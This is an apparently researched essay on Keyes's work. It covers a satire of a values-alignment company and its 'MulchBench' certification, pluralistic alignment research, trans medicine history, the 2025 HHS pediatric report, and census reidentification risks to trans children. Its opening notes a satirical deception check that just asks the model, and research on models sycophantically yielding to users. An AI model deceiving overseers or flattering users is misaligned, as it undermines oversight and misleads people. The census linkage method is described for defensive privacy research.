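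The next step is MulchBench, a benchmark of 4,000 scenarios. It tests whether the model refuses "disallowed" requests, resists users' attempts to trick it, and cites the correct section of the constitution while mulching. It does not measure whether the decisions are morally right. A model with no critical findings receives a certificate stating that it is "Aligned". The company checks for deception by asking the model whether it is being deceptive.

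Hong and colleagues say in a note in their own voice that they do not think all alignment practices are evil. They claim that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough if it lets systems do harm. Their fictional researchers say that refusing to deploy AI is "out of scope" because others already study it. The works cited there are real, and one is a 2024 study of why organisations abandon algorithms, from the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. So fairness researchers do ask whether a system should exist, more than the first satire suggests.

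### How much of alignment the satire reaches

Some alignment researchers also worry about matching models to people's preferences. In *Position* (a workshop paper unrelated to the roadmap with the same short title), Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out that roughly 30% of adults worldwide believe children need physical punishment to be raised properly, and that in some countries most do. A model that matched opinion in those countries would usually recommend hitting children. They argue that a system encoding every group's typical view would still be biased, but would offer a choice of biases.

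However, developers also train models to refuse harmful tasks. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes safety alignment as defining what a model must not do, and criticises it for doing little else. As Kazeev and Phan acknowledge, Sorensen and colleagues also call for limits that rule out unsafe or hateful answers. If these limits worked, a model would refuse to choose people for slaughter whatever the town preferred. The satire therefore applies much more to preference matching than to alignment as a whole.

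MulchBench partly answers this because it tests for refusals, but the company decides which requests to disallow, and a limit is of little use if the people who write it profit from breaking it. Kazeev and Phan's own proposal has a related weakness. They want every model to meet a minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which an honest and efficient mulching company could presumably meet in a country that had legalised mulching. They leave lawful but harmful requests to separate safety limits, but researchers are starting to apply pluralism to those limits too. *PluriHarms* (2026) presents a benchmark in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of each prompt, and proposes that safety systems model disagreement about harm. That may be sensible for a borderline joke, but the satire is a good reason to decide in advance which harms should not depend on local preference.

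The researchers argue for pluralism because a model will reflect somebody's values anyway. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls the usual result a "Silicon Valley default". In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) found that current methods of training models to follow instructions make them worse at adopting different people's judgements and at matching the spread of opinion in a population. Sorensen also tested short written profiles of a person's values, inferred from that person's earlier judgements. The profiles kept more than 70% of the information useful for predicting the person's other judgements. Grouping people by these profiles predicted their judgements far better than sorting them into the same number of demographic groups, so a pluralistic system need not assume, as ValueMulch does, that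 a community thinks alike.

Pluralism can also make a model safer. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* that training that preserved disagreement among raters reduced toxic output by roughly 53% more than training on the majority's judgment. ValueMulch discards disagreement when it throws complaints away.

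In 2021, Keyes advised building for a community of 500 rather than for five billion, which resembles pluralistic alignment. But Keyes's 500 people can raise problems with the developer and can decide not to have the system. Researchers can measure a community's opinions accurately without giving it either power. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) calls pluralistic alignment "necessary but incomplete" when it means only aggregating opinions, because a model may still give in to whichever user it is talking to. Its proposed remedies include changes to how companies govern deployed systems, which is closer to what Keyes wants.

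Distributional matching is also less common than it may seem. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many researchers measure the mismatch between models and populations, but few try to remove it through training. Hong and colleagues are mostly warning about where a line of research could lead.

### Catastrophic risk

In the satires, the papers on autism and auditing, and the two 2021 interviews, Keyes does not say whether they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. They told Yates that people think AI is about the future when it is really "about what is already here", but they were explaining where bias comes from. The closest passage in *Slurry-as-a-Service* is the fictional company's boast that talk of building values into AI helps marketing by making the technology seem sentient and world-changing. This passage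 mocks hype and is not evidence of a position on extinction. The paper also has five authors, and the co-authors' views are not necessarily Keyes's.

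## The turn to trans medicine and data about trans people

When *Slurry-as-a-Service* came out in 2026, Keyes had spent about four years studying the history of gender-affirming care, medical treatment that supports a trans person's gender. In the *Logic(s)* essay, Keyes lists the questions they started with in early 2022: how the field developed, how research became mixed up with providing care, whether policymakers used that research, and what this meant for patients. That year, the governor of Texas directed a state agency to investigate parents whose trans children received such care, but Keyes doesn't tie their decision to study this history to any one event.

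Keyes changed subject but kept an interest in how science and technology help construct the world. In the research on facial recognition, Keyes asked who decides what gender is when a developer labels a photograph, and in the thesis Keyes asks who decides whether a patient's life has improved when a doctor fills in a form. Keyes's 2020 paper on autism had already dealt with medical researchers who did not trust patients' accounts of themselves.

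### Treatment in exchange for data

*Trans Science* covers North America from the 1960s to the 1980s and draws on more than 170 interviews and material from about 30 archives. Keyes points out that people who call for studies of gender-affirming care often treat the care and the studies as new, though both are nearly a century old.

From the mid-1960s, American patients could get psychiatric screening, hormones and surgery at gender identity clinics, many of them in university hospitals. Other doctors thought the treatment disreputable, and the clinics' founders wanted evidence of whether it helped. People who wanted treatment therefore often had to become research subjects.

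The University of Washington's clinic treated 20 patients. According to the University of Washington Libraries' *Dayton/Hunt Collection on Transgender Medicine at the University of Washington*, the research programme ran from about 1967 to 1972 under John Hampson, a psychiatrist who had helped develop the concept of "gender identity" at Johns Hopkins. Patients took extensive tests before and after treatment. They had to live within 300 miles of the hospital, which made follow-up easier. They also had to take a stereotypically male or female name before treatment began.

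Keyes argues that tying care to research, at a time of public hostility, undermined the aims of both patients and researchers. Patients were harmed because some of the conditions served the study more than the person. The same conditions probably helped undermine the research too. A patient who needs an interviewer's approval to get surgery has a strong reason to give the expected answers, and the rule about names would have made patients look more conventional than they were.

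Keyes's boldest claim is that the results then played a minimal role in policy. Keyes argues that people read the studies through the same cultural pressures, and that their real disagreement was over whether a trans life could be a good one. This is hard to prove, because officials can cite a study that didn't influence them or be influenced by one they never mention. Even a large set of interviews, many with people recalling events from half a century ago, can only partly settle the question.

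Keyes also thinks the clinics measured too little. Doctors tended to ask whether a patient had a job or a family. Keyes found one former patient who did stand-up comedy, and two women who had changed their names on the same day and still called each other sisters fifty years later. Questions about work and family can miss such details, but these stories can't establish how patients did on average, and people who fared badly may have been harder to find.

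Finding the clinic's patients was difficult because a wildfire had destroyed its files, which were at a psychiatrist's home in California. Friends of a dead patient, Barbara Dayton, had kept a copy of her medical record. Keyes then inferred from the clinic's rules that most patients would have lived in or near Seattle and changed their names there. The county kept a separate index of name changes from 1947 to 1973. Keyes picked out 22 likely cases and confirmed 12 of them.

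The material is now in the university's library. Keyes meant it to preserve more than the doctors' view. Ten of the 11 interviews Keyes recorded for it are with people who worked or trained at the clinic and one is with a patient, but the collection also includes ten folders of documents by or about patients.

Keyes has since applied this history to current proposals to offer gender-affirming care only within research. In the abstract for a University of Pennsylvania talk, Keyes (2026) noted that some opponents of the care favour such proposals as a way to sideline it, while some supporters of the care hope that enough studies will persuade doubters. If the thesis is right, more studies are unlikely to persuade them.

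### What counts as good evidence

In *Values and Evidence in Gender-Affirming Care* (2024), Keyes and Dietz made a related argument about treating minors today. They were replying to Moti Gorin, a philosopher at Colorado State University, who had distinguished two aims of such treatment. The first is to relieve gender dysphoria (distress about one's sexed body) and the depression that can come with it, and the second is to improve patients' well-being by giving them the body they want. Gorin held that these aims are fundamentally opposed and that the second is not a proper goal for conventional healthcare, which treats or prevents illness. Keyes and Dietz answered that trans people describe their needs in both ways and that the field's main professional standards accept both.

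Keyes and Dietz also objected to how Gorin judged the evidence. Many medical reviewers use GRADE, a system that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high because chance decides who gets the treatment. Observational studies usually start at low, and reviewers can mark either kind down for problems such as bias or small samples. Keyes and Dietz cite the bioethicist Florence Ashley's point that GRADE also disadvantages outcomes patients report themselves, even though psychologists routinely rely on such reports.

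A trial of an antidepressant can measure depression by questionnaire and still earn a high rating, provided the patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. Self-reports become a problem when patients do know, because hope can influence their answers. People taking hormones soon know because their bodies change. Reviewers therefore have a reason to mark these studies down, but the same problem would make it hard for gender-affirming care to reach the top rating however well it worked.

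Keyes and Dietz argue that other fields of medicine manage with similar gaps in evidence. In the guidelines of the Infectious Diseases Society of America, 37% of the strong recommendations rest on expert consensus alone, and many surgical procedures have no randomised trial behind them. They conclude that trans medicine "simply is normal medicine". The comparison shows that doctors often act on weak evidence, but not that they should do so here. A critic could reply that a treatment that may leave a teenager infertile needs better support than most.

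### The health department's report

The US Department of Health and Human Services sided with the critic the following year. Its *Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (2025), which President Trump had ordered, assessed existing systematic reviews of treatment for minors. It rated the quality of the evidence "very low" for the effects of any treatment on psychological outcomes, quality of life, regret and long-term health. That rating means the true effects probably differ a good deal from what the studies reported, not that the treatments fail.

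Those reviews also found little evidence of harm, but HHS warned that this did not show the treatment was safe, because studies had not tracked harms properly. It listed risks including infertility, sexual dysfunction and weaker bones, based on what doctors know about the drugs and the body. It argued that doctors should refuse the treatment even when patients want it, because the risks are more certain than the benefits.

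HHS added that neither satisfaction nor regret is enough to show whether a treatment was medically justified, since a patient can be pleased with a treatment that did no good. This is the central disagreement with Keyes and Dietz, who want trans people's testimony about the value of their care to count as evidence. The patient's own judgement is hard to set aside if part of the purpose of treatment is for them to feel at home in their body, but it matters much less if the only purpose is to prevent illness.

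The American Psychiatric Association was the only one of three invited medical organisations to review the report. It wrote that HHS had not clearly explained how it chose studies, had apparently not consulted trans people, their families or their doctors, and had ignored the possible harms of withholding treatment. HHS printed these comments in its *Supplement to Treatment for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria* (2025). The association also sent a list of studies to consider, at least four of which HHS had already discussed. Another reviewer, the bioethicist Johan Bester of Saint Louis University, called the report methodologically rigorous and its findings consistent with other major reviews. HHS also published replies to two unsolicited critical reviews, one by Nadia Dowshen and colleagues and the other by G. Nic Rider and colleagues.

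The association had also complained that nearly all the authors were anonymous. HHS (2025) named nine, including Gorin, when it released the final version in November. Scientific American reported that most of the nine were known critics of gender-affirming care. Five disclosed payments for legal, expert or speaking work on the subject; Gorin reported none. The National Institutes of Health, which is part of HHS, had partly funded Keyes and Dietz's reply to Gorin.

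The authors' views are a reason to check the report carefully, but they don't make the low ratings wrong. People also can't decide what to do from the ratings alone. HHS found little research on psychotherapy for gender dysphoria, yet it presented psychotherapy as an alternative because it is noninvasive. That judgement about risk is reasonable, but it also depends on values, as Keyes and Dietz say all interpretation of evidence does.

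Keyes's claim that results mattered little in the past is harder to apply to the present. HHS notes that health authorities in several countries restricted treatment for minors partly in response to systematic reviews. Evidence seems to have influenced those decisions, even if the authorities could have interpreted the same uncertainty differently.

### Finding trans children in the census

Keyes found the Seattle patients by combining two harmless-looking sources, the clinic's rules and an index of name changes. A hostile government could use the same method on living people. In *How Census Data Put Trans Children at Risk* (Scientific American, September 2022), Keyes and Abraham Flaxman, a health metrics researcher at the University of Washington, warned that this method might work with the US census.

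Suppose the 2010 census recorded only one Black four-year-old on a block, a boy, and the 2020 census recorded only one Black 14-year-old there, a girl. Someone comparing the two censuses could guess that this is the same child and that she is trans.

Flaxman and Keyes (2022) simulated the population of Texas in *The risk of linked census data to transgender children* to see how often such guesses would be right. They took about 3.1 million children under eight in 2010, designated a small share of them as trans using rates from a national health survey, and aged everyone by ten years. They assumed 23% would still live at the same address, which left 1,424 trans children whom the comparison could expose.

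They then tested two ways of protecting the data. The Census Bureau's older method, swapping, exchanges the locations of some households. Its newer one, TopDown, adds small random errors to the counts and adjusts them so that blocks, counties and states still add up. The simulation gave these results, which Flaxman presented at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Privacy Concerns* (2023):

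| Protection | Trans children identified | Other children wrongly flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 657 | 69,527 | 0.94% |
| Swapping | 605 | 77,426 | 0.78% |
| TopDown | 170 | 36,267 | 0.47% |

The magazine article oversells the result by telling readers that the risk is not theoretical and reporting the 605 correct flags but not the 77,426 false alarms. With swapping, about one flag in 129 was correct. Picking children at random would have been right about once in 500 tries, so the attack was roughly four times as accurate as chance but still almost always wrong. The flags also did not include names. However, a state could narrow the list with school or medical records, and wrongly flagged families could also be investigated.

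The simulation probably made the attack too easy in some respects. Flaxman acknowledged that it assumed people report the same race in both censuses and block boundaries don't move. An attacker would also have to rebuild a list of individuals from the bureau's published tables. Bureau researchers reported in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) that the 2010 tables allowed accurate reconstruction. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022) disputes the conclusions drawn from an earlier version of that exercise, because many different lists can fit the same tables and matching one of them does not establish who anyone is.

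Some researchers who use census data had complained that the added errors would make their work harder. Keyes and Flaxman, who also use the data, defended the change but thought the bureau could do better. In *The Risk of Linked Census Data to Transgender Youth*, Flaxman and Keyes (2025) updated the number of children identified under TopDown to 194, 68% fewer than under swapping, and concluded that TopDown gave the most protection possible against this kind of attack.

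### Passports and subpoenas

Random errors in published tables don't protect people's privacy when a government can demand the original records. In December 2025, Keyes and three co-authors published *Gender Politics and the Weaponization of Personal Data* (Ringrose, Larkin et al., 2025), which describes several such demands by the Trump administration.

In July of that year the Justice Department announced that it had sent more than 20 subpoenas to doctors and clinics in investigations into gender-affirming care for minors. One theory was that providers had committed fraud by billing for a condition such as an endocrine disorder when they were treating gender dysphoria. In at least one case the department asked for patients' names, dates of birth, social security numbers and intake forms. HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, allows providers to disclose records to law enforcement for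 investigations. Ringrose and colleagues say the investigations contributed to several large hospital systems' decisions to stop or restrict the care.

A fraud investigator needs some patient records to check whether a bill was accurate, so the objection applies most strongly to the breadth of the demands. Ringrose and colleagues do not discuss whether any provider had misbilled.

They also criticise a new passport policy, which the Supreme Court allowed to take effect in November 2025 while litigation continued. Applicants must list the sex assigned to them at birth and can no longer choose "X". A trans woman may therefore have to show a document marked "M" at a border or to an employer, which reveals that she is trans and puts her at risk of harassment. Because banks and other organisations rely on passport data, the mismatch can also spread to their records.

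Ringrose and colleagues blame the administration's hostility to trans people, but also earlier governments of both parties, which linked health funding to digital records and centralised licensing data to fight terrorism without taking the risk of abuse seriously enough. They call for comprehensive federal privacy protections and note that state officials have defeated some federal subpoenas for patient data.

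Ringrose and colleagues also say that LGBTQ+ people need to be counted accurately so that resources reach them and discrimination is easier to detect, but warn that data collected with good intentions can later be used for surveillance. They don't say how to decide when a count is worth the risk. As a modest safeguard for historical records, the library that holds Keyes's collection restricts access to the index of patients and requires anyone who writes about the patients to use pseudonyms.
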